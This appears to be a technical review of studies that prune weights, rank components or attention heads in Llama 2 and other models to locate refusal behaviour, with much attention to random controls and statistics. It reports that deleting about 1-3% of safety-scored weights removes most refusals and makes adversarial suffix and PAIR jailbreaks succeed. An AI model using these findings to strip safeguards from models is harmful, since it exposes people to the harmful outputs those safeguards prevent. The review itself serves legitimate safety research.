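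*Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods* (Su, Chen and colleagues, 2020) tested SNIP and two other methods on image classifiers. Each method selects a small network to train from its initial weights. The researchers kept the number of surviving weights in each layer but shuffled their positions, and the trained networks were just as accurate. Computing the selection scores on scrambled images with random labels didn't reduce accuracy either. They then used a simple rule to set the share of weights to keep in each layer, and chose those weights at random. With 90% of the weights removed, one such "random ticket" reached 93.77% accuracy on a standard image test, compared with 93.65% for SNIP and 93.70% for the full network.

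Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization*, got the same result from shuffling with four methods that had beaten plain random pruning. Comparing these methods only with plain random pruning would therefore have suggested that they found important weights, when they had only found a good proportion of weights to prune in each layer. Singh and Liu (2021), in *Why is Pruning at Initialization Immune to Reinitializing and Shuffling?*, concluded that shuffling made little difference because it hardly changed the distribution of the surviving weights.

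Other methods do choose useful individual weights. Frankle and colleagues found that shuffling hurt performance when they pruned the smallest weights after training. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) presents a method that consistently beats shuffled versions of its own selections. Safety studies prune trained models without retraining them, so the 2020 failures do not necessarily apply to them, but those failures are a reason to run the layer-matched test each time.

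Orgad and colleagues built a control of this kind for weights. They ran the targeted method first and counted how many weights it removed from each matrix in every layer. Within each matrix, they sorted the removed weights into 20 bins by absolute size, then drew the same number of other weights at random from each bin. Pruning each of three such random sets left both harmful answers and utility close to their original levels. They chose not to match the weights' rows or neurons, because those are part of what the score is used to find.

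Random weights matched to the targeted weights by size can still differ from them in activity. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) addresses this for internal features by choosing random ones that are active as often and as strongly as the targeted ones. For individual weights, a researcher could match Wanda scores computed on ordinary text.

Layer matching is still needed when weights are ranked within rows, because set difference then spares different numbers of weights in different matrices. Wei and colleagues found less overlap between top safety and top utility weights in MLP matrices than in attention matrices, so set difference removes a larger share of the MLP weights. The distribution across layers can vary much more when all weights are ranked in a single list, as in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), whose score estimates the change in the whole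 model's loss.

The way pruning is spread across layers can have a large effect on its own. *PALS* (2026) varied the share of weights pruned from each layer at random, within five percentage points of the target, and got a perplexity of 24.37. When it set the shares using a gradient-based score much like SNIP, summed over each layer, perplexity was 38.61. The random shares were all close to even, so the result mainly shows that the gradient-based spread was poor. A safety study that used SNIP to set the spread but pruned its random control evenly across layers could mistake this kind of damage for a loss of safety.

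### The candidate pool

A random control should also follow the same restrictions as the targeted method. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) studies models that route each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. For each question, the method switches off 1 to 25 experts that seem to hold the answer, excluding certain layers. Its random control switches off the same number of experts and excludes the same layers.

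In safety studies, the pool matters most when the targeted method protects utility. If a control draws 2.41% of an attention matrix at random from all its weights, it will delete about 20,000 that set difference with *p* at 5 would protect. It may do more harm to ordinary ability for that reason alone. Two random controls can separate the effects:

- Drawing from all the weights tests the whole procedure, including the protection of utility.
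- Drawing only from the unprotected weights tests whether the safety score adds anything to that protection.

The study of experts has a second control, which switches off the experts found for one question while the model answers another. If the model still fails, the experts probably serve that style of question rather than a particular fact. An equivalent control for refusals would run the same scoring and protection on an unrelated behaviour, delete whatever this selects, and check whether the model still refuses. Orgad and colleagues use another demanding control, keeping the top-scoring weights and deleting the next-highest group. This also reduced harmful answers, but consistently less than deleting the top group. Deleting random weights is a weaker test, because most weights in a large model hardly matter individually.

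### Unequal tuning

Targeted methods usually have settings to tune, and researchers report the ones that worked best. Wei and colleagues searched values of *p* and *q* between 0.1 and 90 for set difference, and between 50 and 4,000 for the two ranks in orthogonal projection. The only setting for their random deletions was the amount to delete.

Searching over settings favours the targeted method partly through luck. Suppose 20 settings all have a true ASR of 50%, and each is measured on 100 prompts with independent errors. The highest of the 20 measurements will average about 59%, while a single random deletion with the same true ASR will average 50%. In practice the inflation is smaller, because all the settings are tested on the same prompts, so their errors are correlated. This inflation cannot explain the rise from near zero to over 90% that Wei and colleagues report, but it could easily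 explain a gap of five or ten points.

Choosing the settings on one set of prompts and testing on another removes this luck. Wei and colleagues describe no separate set for choosing settings. Orgad and colleagues used 100 validation prompts to choose theirs and tested on a separate dataset. They decided in advance to take the setting with the highest accuracy among those that kept the harmfulness score below 0.1. If no setting met that target, they took the one with the lowest harmfulness score among those that lowered accuracy by no more than 10%.

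A method that tries 20 sizes and degrees of protection may find a better trade-off than one that tries a single size, even if its score carries no information about safety. This advantage is real, so testing on held-out prompts does not remove it. The random control therefore needs the same number of attempts, the same validation prompts and the same rule for picking a winner.

A stricter remedy is to repeat the whole procedure on data from which the signal is missing. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) treats the labels within each pair of examples as interchangeable, reruns its adaptive selection on that basis, and tests whether the real result is unusual among the reruns. For refusals, a researcher could shuffle the calibration examples so that the "safety" and "utility" sets each contain a random mix of refusals and ordinary answers, then run the scoring,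 set difference and search for settings as before. If the difference between refusals and ordinary text guided the real selection, that selection should beat the shuffled ones. The paper notes that passing such a test does not show that the selected set is minimal or unique.

### Prompts and random draws

An ASR of *p* measured on *n* prompts has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

which is 5 percentage points for an ASR of 0.5 and 100 prompts. If two deletions face separate sets of 100 prompts, the standard error of the gap between them is about 7 points, so a gap has to reach about 14 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Using 400 prompts halves these figures.

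Giving both models the same prompts also helps, because only the prompts on which they differ are informative about the gap between them. Suppose the model with the targeted deletion complies with 60 of 100 prompts and the model with the random deletion complies with 50. The targeted model might comply with those same 50 and 10 more. If the two deletions were equally effective, a split that one-sided would have a probability of about 0.002. The targeted model might instead comply with 30 prompts that the random model refuses and refuse 20 that the random model complies with. A split at least that uneven would have a probability of about 0.20. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) makes this kind of paired comparison between targeted and matched random deletions on the same 100 examples.

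More prompts cannot make up for too few random draws. A thousand prompts give a precise ASR for one random deletion, but another draw may behave quite differently. In one test, *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) removed six random layers from a small Qwen model five times, with a new draw each time. The draw that included the first layer raised perplexity to 204,370, while the other four averaged 350. The mean of all five is about 41,000, far from every individual result. If one draw in five removes a critical layer, a study with three draws will miss the effect about half the time.

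A rank test needs no assumption about the shape of this distribution. If the safety score carries no information, the targeted selection is just one more random draw, equally likely to take any place in the ranking. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the usual formula for the p-value, where *b* is the number of random draws that do at least as well as the real selection and *N* is the number of draws:

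$$\frac{1+b}{N+1}$$

With *N* random draws, the p-value cannot fall below 1/(*N* + 1), even when the targeted selection beats every draw. Three draws give 0.25 at best, 19 give 0.05 and 99 give 0.01. Strictly, the draws must come from the same pool as the targeted selection, including the targeted weights. Orgad and colleagues exclude those weights, which makes little difference when they are a tiny part of the pool.

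Studies commonly use three random draws, which can still be persuasive when the gap is very large. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) shifted the activity of neurons tied to one language, then shifted random neurons in the same layers by the same relative amount. In the SmolLM3-3B model, the damage to the targeted language was 1.395 for the chosen neurons and 0.010 for the random ones, averaged over three draws. The study of resistance to steering also used three random sets, but its gap was much smaller and needs more draws to support it. Removing 26 features linked to self-correction lowered the rate at which the model resisted steering from 3.8% to 2.8%, while removing the random sets raised it to 4.2% on average.

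Computing time is rarely a good reason to stop at three random draws. Wei and colleagues report that a typical pruning run on Llama2-7B-chat takes 0.2 GPU hours, so 19 draws would take about four hours on one GPU. When each run is short, researchers can make many draws. For example, *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) added random directions of matched size to a model's activity. It used three sets of 200 directions and did not discard any direction because of its result.

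Testing many things at once creates false positives. The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis found activity that seemed to predict the emotions shown, because it did not correct for the number of comparisons. A pruning study with three versions of ASR, two models and four budgets makes 24 comparisons, and about one of them will pass the 5% threshold by chance. The simplest correction is to divide the threshold by 24, but a rank test would then need at least 479 draws. Naming one main comparison before the experiment requires far fewer draws.

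The choice of random comparison also determines how hard the test is to pass. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that simple classifiers could identify the sentiment of film reviews from any layer of BERT far better than guessing, but no layer did significantly better than the same layer in 100 copies of BERT with random weights. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) lets researchers adjust the difficulty by requiring a candidate part of the network to beat a chosen fraction of random parts, which can be larger than the candidate. A safety study could do the same by letting the random control delete two or ten times as many weights as the targeted pruning.

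### A design for comparing the three criteria

The following design compares rank components, since all three criteria can select them.

1. **Prompts.** Use separate prompts for scoring, for choosing sizes and for the final test, with at least 400 in the test. Score the replies with a judge model and measure coherence separately.
2. **Selection.** In each matrix, choose *k* output directions in three ways: the top *k* from ActSVD on refusals, the *k* left singular vectors of the weights with the smallest singular values, and *k* at random from the full ActSVD list. Make 19 random draws. Using the same *k* in every matrix gives all the criteria the same spread over layers.
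3. **Protection.** Project the same top utility directions out of every edit, so that no criterion has better protection than another.
4. **Sizes.** Run every selection at the same six values of *k*, from 1 to 1,000. Record the rank, the squared norm of the change, the change in output on refusals and on ordinary text, and the utility lost.
5. **Tuning.** For each selection, including each random draw, use the validation prompts to find the size with the highest ASR among those that cost at most 0.03 in accuracy and leave replies coherent. Then run the final test once.
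6. **Analysis.** As the main comparison, rank the targeted ASR among the 19 random ones. Compare targeted with low-singular-value deletion prompt by prompt, and report the results at equal rank and equal norm as secondary.

The comparison takes 126 runs, with 21 selections at six sizes each. Wei and colleagues say removing ranks from Llama2-7B-chat takes between half an hour and one hour of GPU time, so all the runs would take three to five days on one GPU.

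## Removing what scores highest for safety

The original experiment on safety-targeted deletion used Llama2-7B-chat and Llama2-13B-chat. Wei and colleagues chose this family because the weights were public and Meta had trained the models extensively for safety. They list the shortage of other such models as a limitation. From both models, they deleted the weights and rank components that scored highest on refusals collected from the 7B model. Before any deletion, the 7B model refused nearly every bare request and had an average accuracy of 0.58.

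### Deleting the top scorers outright

In the simplest version, Wei and colleagues deleted the weights or rank components that scored highest for safety, without checking whether the model also needed them for ordinary text. Deleting the top weights chosen by either SNIP or Wanda ended the 7B model's refusals, but accuracy fell to about 0.35. Deleting only the top one of 4,096 rank components also ended refusals and lowered accuracy to 0.38. The 13B model behaved similarly.

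Guessing would give about the same accuracy, 0.375. A broken model can score a little lower if it keeps choosing an answer that happens to be wrong more often than right.

When a model is this badly broken, its failure to refuse is no evidence that the deleted parts had a special role in safety. Phrase matching hides this problem, and so do some judge models. Orgad and colleagues read the output of their pruned models and found that a judge that checked only for harmful content was unreliable, because it could not distinguish a real answer from harmful text that a damaged model had copied from a long prompt.

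The weights that score highest for safety must include many that the model needs for any kind of text, because deleting them does more damage than their number can explain. Wei and colleagues give the size of this deletion as the top 0.01%, which is less than one weight in a row of 4,096, so they may have meant a fraction of 0.01, or 1%. Even 1% is less than the 2% to 3% that they deleted in other runs, which left the model well above chance. The rank result supports the same conclusion, because the direction that ActSVD ranks first carries the most output during refusals, and much of that output is probably just what the model needs to write an English sentence.

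### Sparing what ordinary text needs

The results change when the deletion spares whatever scores highly on ordinary instructions. Set difference does this for weights, and orthogonal projection does it for ranks. The table shows Llama2-7B-chat with bare requests. The last column gives the share of the intact model's margin over guessing (0.58 − 0.375 = 0.205) that each deletion removed.

| Deleted | ASR | Accuracy | Above-chance accuracy lost |
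|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | about 0 | 0.58 | none |
| Top-scoring weights | close to 1 | about 0.35 | all |
| Top rank component | close to 1 | 0.38 | 98% |
| 0.86% of weights, utility spared | 0.06 | 0.58 | none |
| 0.94% of weights, utility spared | 0.21 | 0.55 | 15% |
| 2.10% of weights, utility spared | 0.70 | 0.53 | 24% |
| 2.41% of weights, utility spared | 0.92 | 0.51 | 34% |
| Six ranks, utility spared | 0.71 | 0.58 | none |

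Deleting 2.41% of the weights, or about 156 million of them, made the model comply with 92 of the 100 prompts. This model is far from broken, so the result is much better evidence than the outright deletions, though the model had still lost about a third of its above-chance accuracy. Wei and colleagues report only the average over the six benchmarks, so the fall of 0.07 could be seven points on each or 42 points on one.

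The study's abstracts make the loss of utility sound smaller. The preprint's abstract describes the removal as "only mildly impacting utility", while in the published abstract Wei and colleagues write "without significantly impacting utility". Both phrases fit the six-rank result better than the 2.41% result. Later papers have simplified the finding further. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026), which presents a method for making safety training more resistant to pruning, cites Wei and colleagues among works showing that pruning 1–5% of neurons badly damages safety with little effect on general ability. The "neurons" in Wei and colleagues' figures are single weights, however. Deleting 2% of the weights in every row leaves every hidden unit in place with slightly fewer connections, rather than removing 2% of the units.

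The trade-off between ASR and accuracy was much the same whether the calibration data contained whole refusals or only their opening words, which suggests that the method mainly finds weights involved in starting a refusal.

### Weights and ranks at equal cost

On the 7B model, deleting six ranks is more specific than deleting weights. The six-rank deletion reached an ASR of 0.71 with accuracy at 0.58, whereas when Wei and colleagues deleted enough weights to reach an ASR of 0.70, accuracy was 0.53. Among the listed weight deletions, the one that kept accuracy at 0.58 produced an ASR of only 0.06. With 100 prompts per test, chance cannot explain the gap between 0.06 and 0.71.

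Six ranks out of 4,096 is 0.15%, far below the 2.5% in the paper's abstract. The 2.5% reflects the limit Wei and colleagues set for this experiment, under 100 ranks per matrix. Changing more ranks, up to 96, did not help and gave an ASR of 0.67 or 0.68 at an accuracy of 0.59.

Six is the maximum for a single matrix, however. The deletion applies to each of the seven matrices in all 32 blocks, so it can remove up to 1,344 directions across the model. A rank-six change to a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns takes about 49,000 numbers to specify, or 0.29% of the number of entries. By that measure, the rank deletion is still smaller than the weight deletion, but by a factor of about eight instead of the sixteen found by comparing the percentages of ranks and weights removed.

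A model with an accuracy of 0.58 may still have lost some abilities. Another six-rank deletion scored 0.59, slightly above the intact model, so differences of 0.01 are probably noise. The benchmarks are all multiple-choice, so they don't test writing. When Orgad and colleagues pruned weights that support harmful answers, they measured a wider set of abilities, including mathematics, code and instruction following. Instruction following declined most, partly because the pruned models refused too often. Their deletion had a different target, so a model that has lost its refusals may not decline in the same way, but the six benchmarks wouldn't detect it if it did.

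### The larger model

The weight result replicates on Llama2-13B-chat, but the rank result mostly does not. Deleting 1.72% of the weights, chosen to spare utility, gave an ASR of 0.96 and an accuracy of 0.54, and deleting 1.46% gave 0.86 and 0.55. The best four rank deletions that kept accuracy at 0.60 or above reached an ASR of only 0.30 to 0.41. One rank deletion reached 0.91, but accuracy fell to 0.52.

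The highest accuracy among these edited 13B models was 0.62. If the intact model scores about the same, deleting 1.72% of the weights removed a third of its above-chance accuracy, and the rank deletion with an ASR of 0.91 removed about 40%. Weight deletion therefore did better than rank deletion at high ASR, the reverse of the result on the smaller model. At accuracies of 0.60 and above, rank deletion may still do slightly better. Its highest ASR there was 0.41, compared with 0.30 for weight deletion, but with 100 prompts that gap could be due to chance.

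The rank result may be weaker because the deletions were larger. All the rank results that Wei and colleagues list for the 13B model allow changes of up to 120 ranks, and none uses as few as six. Whether removing only a few directions would work on this model is still unknown. The larger model might also spread refusal over more directions, or mix it more closely with ordinary text. Two models from one family are too few to decide between these explanations, and the claim that ranks isolate safety better than weights rests on the 7B model alone.

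### Suffixes and repeated sampling

Small deletions did much more damage to safety when the prompts included an adversarial suffix or the model answered five times with random sampling. Deleting 0.46% of the 7B model's weights left the attack success rate (ASR) at 0.06 for bare requests, but the ASR was 0.94 with a suffix and 0.84 with repeated sampling. Accuracy after this deletion was 0.55. Deleting 0.86% kept accuracy at 0.58 and gave an ASR of 0.97 with a suffix and 0.89 with repeated sampling.

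The 13B model shows the clearest change. Wei and colleagues computed their suffixes on 7B models, and those suffixes never worked on the intact 13B model. After the team deleted 0.53% of the 13B model's weights, the same suffixes succeeded on 84% of prompts, and the model's accuracy was 0.60. The deletion accounts for the whole rise, but this result does not show whether deleting other weights would have had the same effect.

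Wei and colleagues conclude that models are more fragile in adversarial conditions, but their tests also differed in whether they used a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model reads before the user's message. Bare requests came with one, while the suffix and sampling tests left it out. The sampling test also dropped the markers that normally surround a user's message. A pruned model may therefore refuse a bare request because of the system prompt and comply in the other tests because the prompt is missing. Running the pruned models on bare requests without a system prompt would show how much the suffix itself contributes.

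These two tests also rank the methods poorly. In the 7B model, every listed deletion that spared utility scored at least 0.94 with a suffix and 0.84 with repeated sampling, whether it removed 0.46% of the weights or 2.99%. The six-rank deletion scored 0.97 and about 0.91. When nearly every attack succeeds, the scores cannot be used to distinguish a precise deletion from a crude one, so most of the useful comparison comes from the bare requests.

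### Attention heads chosen by probing

The only other selection method in the experiment picks attention heads, the parallel units into which each attention layer is divided. Llama2-7B-chat has 1,024 of them. Wei and colleagues gave the model 420 harmful and 420 harmless instructions, then trained a linear classifier on each head's outputs to tell the two kinds apart, a technique called probing. They treated the heads with the most accurate classifiers as safety-critical and deleted between 10 and 300 of them.

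This consistently worked less well than deleting weights by set difference, giving a lower ASR at the same accuracy on both models. Wei and colleagues take this to mean that a head can carry information about harmfulness without being responsible for refusals. *Tripwire* (2026) raises a similar objection to other methods that pick neurons with a classifier, since those neurons may only correlate with the safety judgement and some may matter for text in general. It adds that these methods put no limit on the share of neurons they select by mistake.

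The probe is a weak baseline, though. For more than half the heads, it distinguished harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy, and even for the worst head in the 7B model it reached 78%. Accuracy was measured on the 240 instructions held out from training, so 97% and 98% differ by only two or three instructions, and the order of the top heads must be partly luck. Deleting whole heads also removes everything else they do, without protecting the model's handling of ordinary text, and it leaves the MLP untouched.

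Most of the refusal behaviour may be in the MLP. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) copied weights from safety-trained models into matching base models without safety training, instead of removing weights. In two pairs of models and on four benchmarks, copying the MLP weights restored at least 2.7 times as much refusal of malicious prompts as copying the attention weights. However, when the researchers copied over one block after another, adding more safety-trained blocks could reduce refusals in five of six sequences.

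Removing attention heads can still greatly weaken safety when researchers choose the heads differently. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025), which proposes a way to spread safety over more heads, reports that Llama 3 normally refused harmful requests but answered them fluently after losing 50 selected heads. The poor result in the earlier study may therefore have more to do with how its probe chose heads than with how much heads matter to safety.

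As a Qwen model lost more heads, it instead gave increasingly frequent vague replies that began "I'm sorry, but I'm not sure what you mean by". These made up 0% of its replies with 50 heads removed, 4% with 100, 36% with 150 and 46% with 200. Phrase matching would count them as refusals because they contain "I'm sorry", although the model seems confused. It would therefore understate the loss of safety in this model, whereas it could overstate the loss in the broken Llama 2 models.

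### The missing controls

Wei and colleagues compare six selections in this experiment: top weights by SNIP, top weights by Wanda, SNIP with set difference, probed heads, the top ActSVD rank, and ActSVD with orthogonal projection. All six use data about harmful requests. The comparison does not include deleting a random 2% to 3% of the weights, random directions, or the directions with the smallest singular values in the weights. They delete weights at random only in a separate experiment on the weights least relevant to safety. *How Fragile Is On-Device Language Model Safety?* (Karamat and Chamon, 2026) reports a similar ASR of 91% for the 7B model after deleting 2.95% of the weights, chosen by Wanda with set difference, but leaves random and magnitude-based baselines to future work.

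Outright deletion ended refusals but destroyed the model, while set difference ended most refusals and left the model working, so sparing utility matters. The safety score's contribution is untested, because no arm spares utility in the same way and then picks weights without regard to safety. Removing a random draw of 2.41% from the unprotected weights would test it.

Pruning such a draw probably would not stop the model from refusing bare requests, because the intact model refuses them so completely. A large effect is harder to rule out in the suffix and sampling tests, where removing half a percent of the weights was enough to bring the ASR close to its ceiling. A model that has lost 15% of its above-chance accuracy may also have lost some of its resistance to strange prompts, whichever weights were removed. The random arm would therefore be most informative in the suffix and sampling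 tests.

Deleting an equal number of random directions would be a weak control for the rank result. Six random dimensions hold only 0.15% of the squared output on average, whereas the directions that ActSVD selects hold far more of the output on refusals, even after the projection has removed whatever lies along the protected ones. A better control would protect the same utility directions and delete enough random ones to change the layer's output on ordinary text by the same amount as ActSVD's deletion does.

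The results also lack error bars. Wei and colleagues repeated the experiment on the least relevant weights with three random seeds but describe no repeats for the most relevant weights. Using different calibration examples could remove somewhat different weights. That matters little for a rise in ASR from about 0 to 0.92, but more for the ranking of methods on the 13B model, where the gaps at high accuracy are around ten points.

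### Random removal in newer models

Studies of newer models have run several random controls of matched size. In the strictest, Orgad and colleagues removed random weights that matched the targeted ones by matrix and weight size. This had no noticeable effect on Llama 3.1 8B or on Qwen2.5 14B and 32B. Because the targeted weights support harmful answers, the result is only indirect evidence about refusal.

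The deletions were also tiny, between 0.0005% and 0.001% of the parameters, or 40,000 to 80,000 weights in an 8-billion-parameter model. Orgad and colleagues expected a random deletion of this size to do nothing. Wei and colleagues removed a share of Llama 2's weights at least 2,400 times as large. The newer result shows that removing 80,000 random weights is harmless, but not what removing 156 million would do.

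The second control deleted the next-ranked group of weights instead, and the results varied by model. In both Qwen models, deleting the top group reduced harmful answers much more than deleting the next group did. In Llama 3.1 8B the difference was modest, although deleting the next group harmed instruction following more. The exact order of the scores therefore seems to carry less information in the Llama model. A similar test on refusals would show whether the weights just below the cut-off in Llama 2 matter almost as much as those above it.

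Removing random neurons also had little effect in experiments on whole neurons. *ACTR* (2026), which trains multilingual reasoning models to be safer, tested the neurons it had selected by switching them off. Switching off the same number of random neurons in each layer changed the ASR only marginally. The paper allows that some of the selected neurons may also support general reasoning. *GateBreaker* (2025), a paper on attacks, found that removing random neurons from eight newer models left refusals mostly intact, with an average ASR of 7.8% or 11.8% depending on the pool. Removing the same number of targeted neurons gave an average ASR of 64.9%.

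Training random neurons can improve a model's safety but make it much less useful. *ACTR* also compared training only the selected neurons with training random ones. Training random neurons made Qwen3 8B somewhat safer, but the share of harmless requests it refused rose from 4.4% to 52%. With the selected neurons, that share rose only to 6.4%, and the model refused more of the unsafe requests. Comparing only refusals of harmful requests would have missed most of the difference.

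Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, tested neurons by adding safety instead of removing it. They trained Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma to follow instructions and then to avoid harm, and looked for the neurons whose activity changed most between the two stages. They then ran the model from the first stage and, at every word, replaced the activity of the top 20,000 neurons with values from the safer model. These were 5.7% of the neurons in Llama 2, 4.4% in Mistral and 2.9% in Gemma.

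On one benchmark, overwriting the selected neurons gave the earlier Llama 2 model the full safety gain of the second stage. Mistral recovered 97% of the gain and Gemma 81%. Overwriting the same number of random neurons in each layer had no effect, and differences as large as those between the two selections would occur by chance less than about twice in a million tries.

The random control, however, matches the number of neurons per layer but not the size of the intervention. Chen and colleagues chose the safety neurons because their activity differed most between the two models. Most random neurons differ much less, so overwriting them makes a much smaller change. A researcher could correct for this by overwriting more random neurons until the total change in activity was equal. The experiment also shows that the safety neurons are enough to restore safe behaviour in an earlier model, but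 not that a finished model stops refusing without them.

These controls make it unlikely that a random deletion of equal size would have ended refusals in Llama 2, at least for bare requests. They are weaker evidence of how much of the effect would remain at equal utility, because most of the random deletions barely lowered utility, while targeted ones often lowered it more. A fairer comparison for the 2.41% result would be a random deletion large enough to lower accuracy from 0.58 to 0.51. The six-rank result has no random counterpart, since all of these controls act on weights or neurons.

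## Removing what scores lowest for safety

Wei and colleagues also deleted the weights and rank components with the lowest safety scores, hypothesizing that these parts might work against safety and that the model would be safer without them. For the weights, they compared this with random deletion.

### Lowest-scoring weights against random ones

The team scored the weights of Llama2-7B-chat with SNIP and with Wanda on the short refusals, then deleted the lowest-scoring share of every row. For comparison, they deleted the same share at random. They ran each deletion with three random seeds and plotted only the models whose accuracy stayed above 0.5.

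Randomly deleting only 10% of the weights lowered accuracy below 0.5, which took random deletion off the plot. It also noticeably weakened safety in the suffix and sampling tests. Deleting the lowest-scoring weights kept accuracy above 0.5 and slightly lowered the ASR in both tests. On bare requests, the ASR stayed near zero with up to 55% of the weights gone, whereas deleting 2.41% from the top of the safety ranking had ended most refusals.

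Random deletion also weakened safety in the two tests where small targeted deletions had appeared to weaken it most, so general damage to the model may explain part of that effect. But the targeted deletions removed under 3% of the weights and the random deletion removed 10%, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the effect is due to general damage.

Phrase matching probably exaggerates the harm from random deletion, because broken text raises the ASR. This bias cannot explain why removing what scored lowest for safety lowered the ASR.

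### Why random deletion does worse

Deleting the lowest-scoring weights changes the model much less than deleting the same number at random. If the weights in a row follow a bell curve centred on zero and all the inputs are equally large, Wanda ranks the weights by size alone. The smallest 10% then hold only 0.05% of the row's squared norm, while a random 10% holds 10% on average. The smallest half holds 7.1%, so deleting the lowest-scoring half of the row would change it less than deleting a random tenth.

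Any score that avoids removing large weights with large inputs will beat random deletion in this way, whatever the calibration text. Wanda does so when computed on ordinary text for compression. The result shows that the safety scores can identify weights the model can do without, but not that those weights were harmful.

The lowest-scoring weights are unlikely to work against ordinary refusals, although Wei and colleagues suggest that they "may undermine the model's safety". SNIP drops the sign of a weight's estimated effect, so a weight that strongly opposed refusals would get a high score. The lowest scores go to weights whose deletion should barely affect refusals either way. A researcher looking for harmful weights could keep the sign and delete the weights whose removal should most increase the likelihood of refusal.

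A weight could still be inactive when the model refuses a plain request but active when a suffix is present, so deleting it might block the attack. Testing this would require also deleting the same share of weights by their low scores on ordinary instructions, which the study did not do. If that deletion improved safety equally, the gain would come from light pruning in general.

The gain in the sampling test is also easy to overrate, because five tries magnify small changes. If pruning lowered the chance of complying on a single try from 20% to 15%, the five-try ASR would fall from 67% to 56%. A modest shift in the model's probabilities for the first word could cause that drop without changing which requests it classifies as harmful.

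### Removing the weakest output directions

For the rank version, Wei and colleagues kept the top *r* ActSVD directions of each layer's output on refusals and deleted the rest. This removes the directions with the lowest singular values in the outputs *WX*, rather than in the weight matrix *W*. On the 7B model, ASR in the sampling test fell as they removed more ranks, and the plotted models again kept accuracy above 0.5.

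We would expect the model to keep refusing, because ActSVD deletes the directions that contribute least to the layer's output during refusals. This doesn't explain why ASR fell. The edit may make the model more likely to refuse, since it keeps the directions each layer uses to write "I am sorry" and discards some of what the layer needs for other replies. In the weight experiment, scoring on the short refusals changed ASR more than scoring on whole refusals did, which fits this explanation.

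If the explanation is right, the edited models should also refuse more harmless requests. Wei and colleagues did not test this, and multiple-choice benchmarks would not reveal it. They also describe no random control for rank removal, so it is unknown whether removing the same number of random directions, or the weakest directions on ordinary text, would have had a similar effect.

In the suffix test, the attack success rate varied considerably as more ranks were removed. Wei and colleagues suspect that the precomputed suffixes are the cause, since a suffix that works on the original weights may fail on changed ones even if the new model is no safer. An attacker with access to the pruned model could optimise a new suffix. The small gains on the suffix test from deleting low-scoring weights may have the same cause.

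### The larger model

On Llama2-13B-chat, deleting the weights with the lowest SNIP scores slightly improved resistance in the sampling test, but deleting those with the lowest Wanda scores made it worse. The SNIP result is unclear because the improvement occurred above 40% sparsity according to the text, but below 40% according to the figure caption. Deleting the weakest ActSVD directions helped slightly as long as fewer than 300 of the 5,120 ranks (about 6%) were removed.

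The suffixes never worked on the intact 13B model, and they still failed almost completely after Wei and colleagues deleted up to 45% of the lowest-scoring weights or 750 of the lowest-scoring ranks. Deleting about half a percent of the weights, chosen by set difference, had been enough to make them work. The results on the larger model therefore confirm that low-scoring parts are mostly dispensable for refusals, but give little support to the idea that those parts are harmful.

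Small gains remain uncertain even with three seeds. The shaded bands in the plots show one standard deviation across runs, and three runs give only a rough estimate of it. Every run also used the same 100 test prompts, so the bands leave out the error from using so few prompts.

### Deleting weights linked to unsafe answers

Later work looks for harmful weights more directly, by scoring the model on its own unsafe answers. Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, propose that models contain small subnetworks responsible for unsafe output and that removing them leaves a safer model. Their method works as follows:

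1. They give the model a list of harmful prompts and sort its responses into safe and unsafe with a classifier and a list of refusal phrases. They cap responses at 50 tokens and pick 32 varied examples of each kind.
2. For every weight, they compute a Wanda score on the unsafe responses and divide it by the score on the safe ones.
3. They find the matrix whose top-scoring weights stand out most from the rest, delete the top 10% of its weights, and recompute the scores.
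4. They repeat this until at least 3% of the model's parameters have gone. The stronger version of the method keeps five candidate models at each step, favouring those that assign low probability to unsafe answers and high probability to safe ones.

As a side effect, the division in the second step gives all weights in a column the same value, apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero. The same happens with Wanda's ratio of safety to utility scores. The method should therefore delete more or less whole columns. In the down matrix of an MLP, deleting a column removes a neuron.

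The safety gains are large. Each cell in the table gives the original model's figure first and the pruned model's second. A language model rated utility from 1 to 10.

| Model | Unsafe answers | Harmless requests refused | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 22.8% → 1.2% | 22.7% → 46.0% | 8.07 → 7.13 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 24.2% → 4.3% | 17.7% → 25.3% | 8.78 → 7.67 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.8% → 3.8% | 16.3% → 24.3% | 8.90 → 8.06 |
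| Qwen1.5-7B | 8.0% → 0.7% | 40.2% → 43.0% | 7.40 → 6.97 |
| Gemma 7B | 5.7% → 1.0% | 42.5% → 65.0% | 7.35 → 6.48 |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 20.2% → 3.7% | 43.0% → 24.3% | 8.61 → 7.13 |

Pruning also made Mistral-7B harder to jailbreak. The success rate of PAIR, an attack in which a second language model rewrites the prompt, fell from 54.0% to 21.8%. The success rate of attacks using optimised suffixes fell from 53.2% to 17.5%.

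The abstract calls the utility loss minimal, which is generous for a drop of nearly a point on most of these models. The rise in refusals of harmless requests matters more for interpreting the results. The harmless prompts are a demanding test because they resemble harmful ones, but pruning doubled the share that Mistral-7B refused. The safe examples are answers to harmful prompts, so most are probably refusals. Pruning that preserves refusals at the expense of everything else would produce this side effect.

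Mistral-7B's refusal rate rose more on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, however, so the change was not just a uniform shift towards refusing. Si and colleagues report that its refusal rate on harmful prompts rose from 55.7% to 93.2%, and the gap between the two rates widened from 33 to 47 percentage points. The fine-tuned Llama 3 model even refused fewer harmless requests after pruning.

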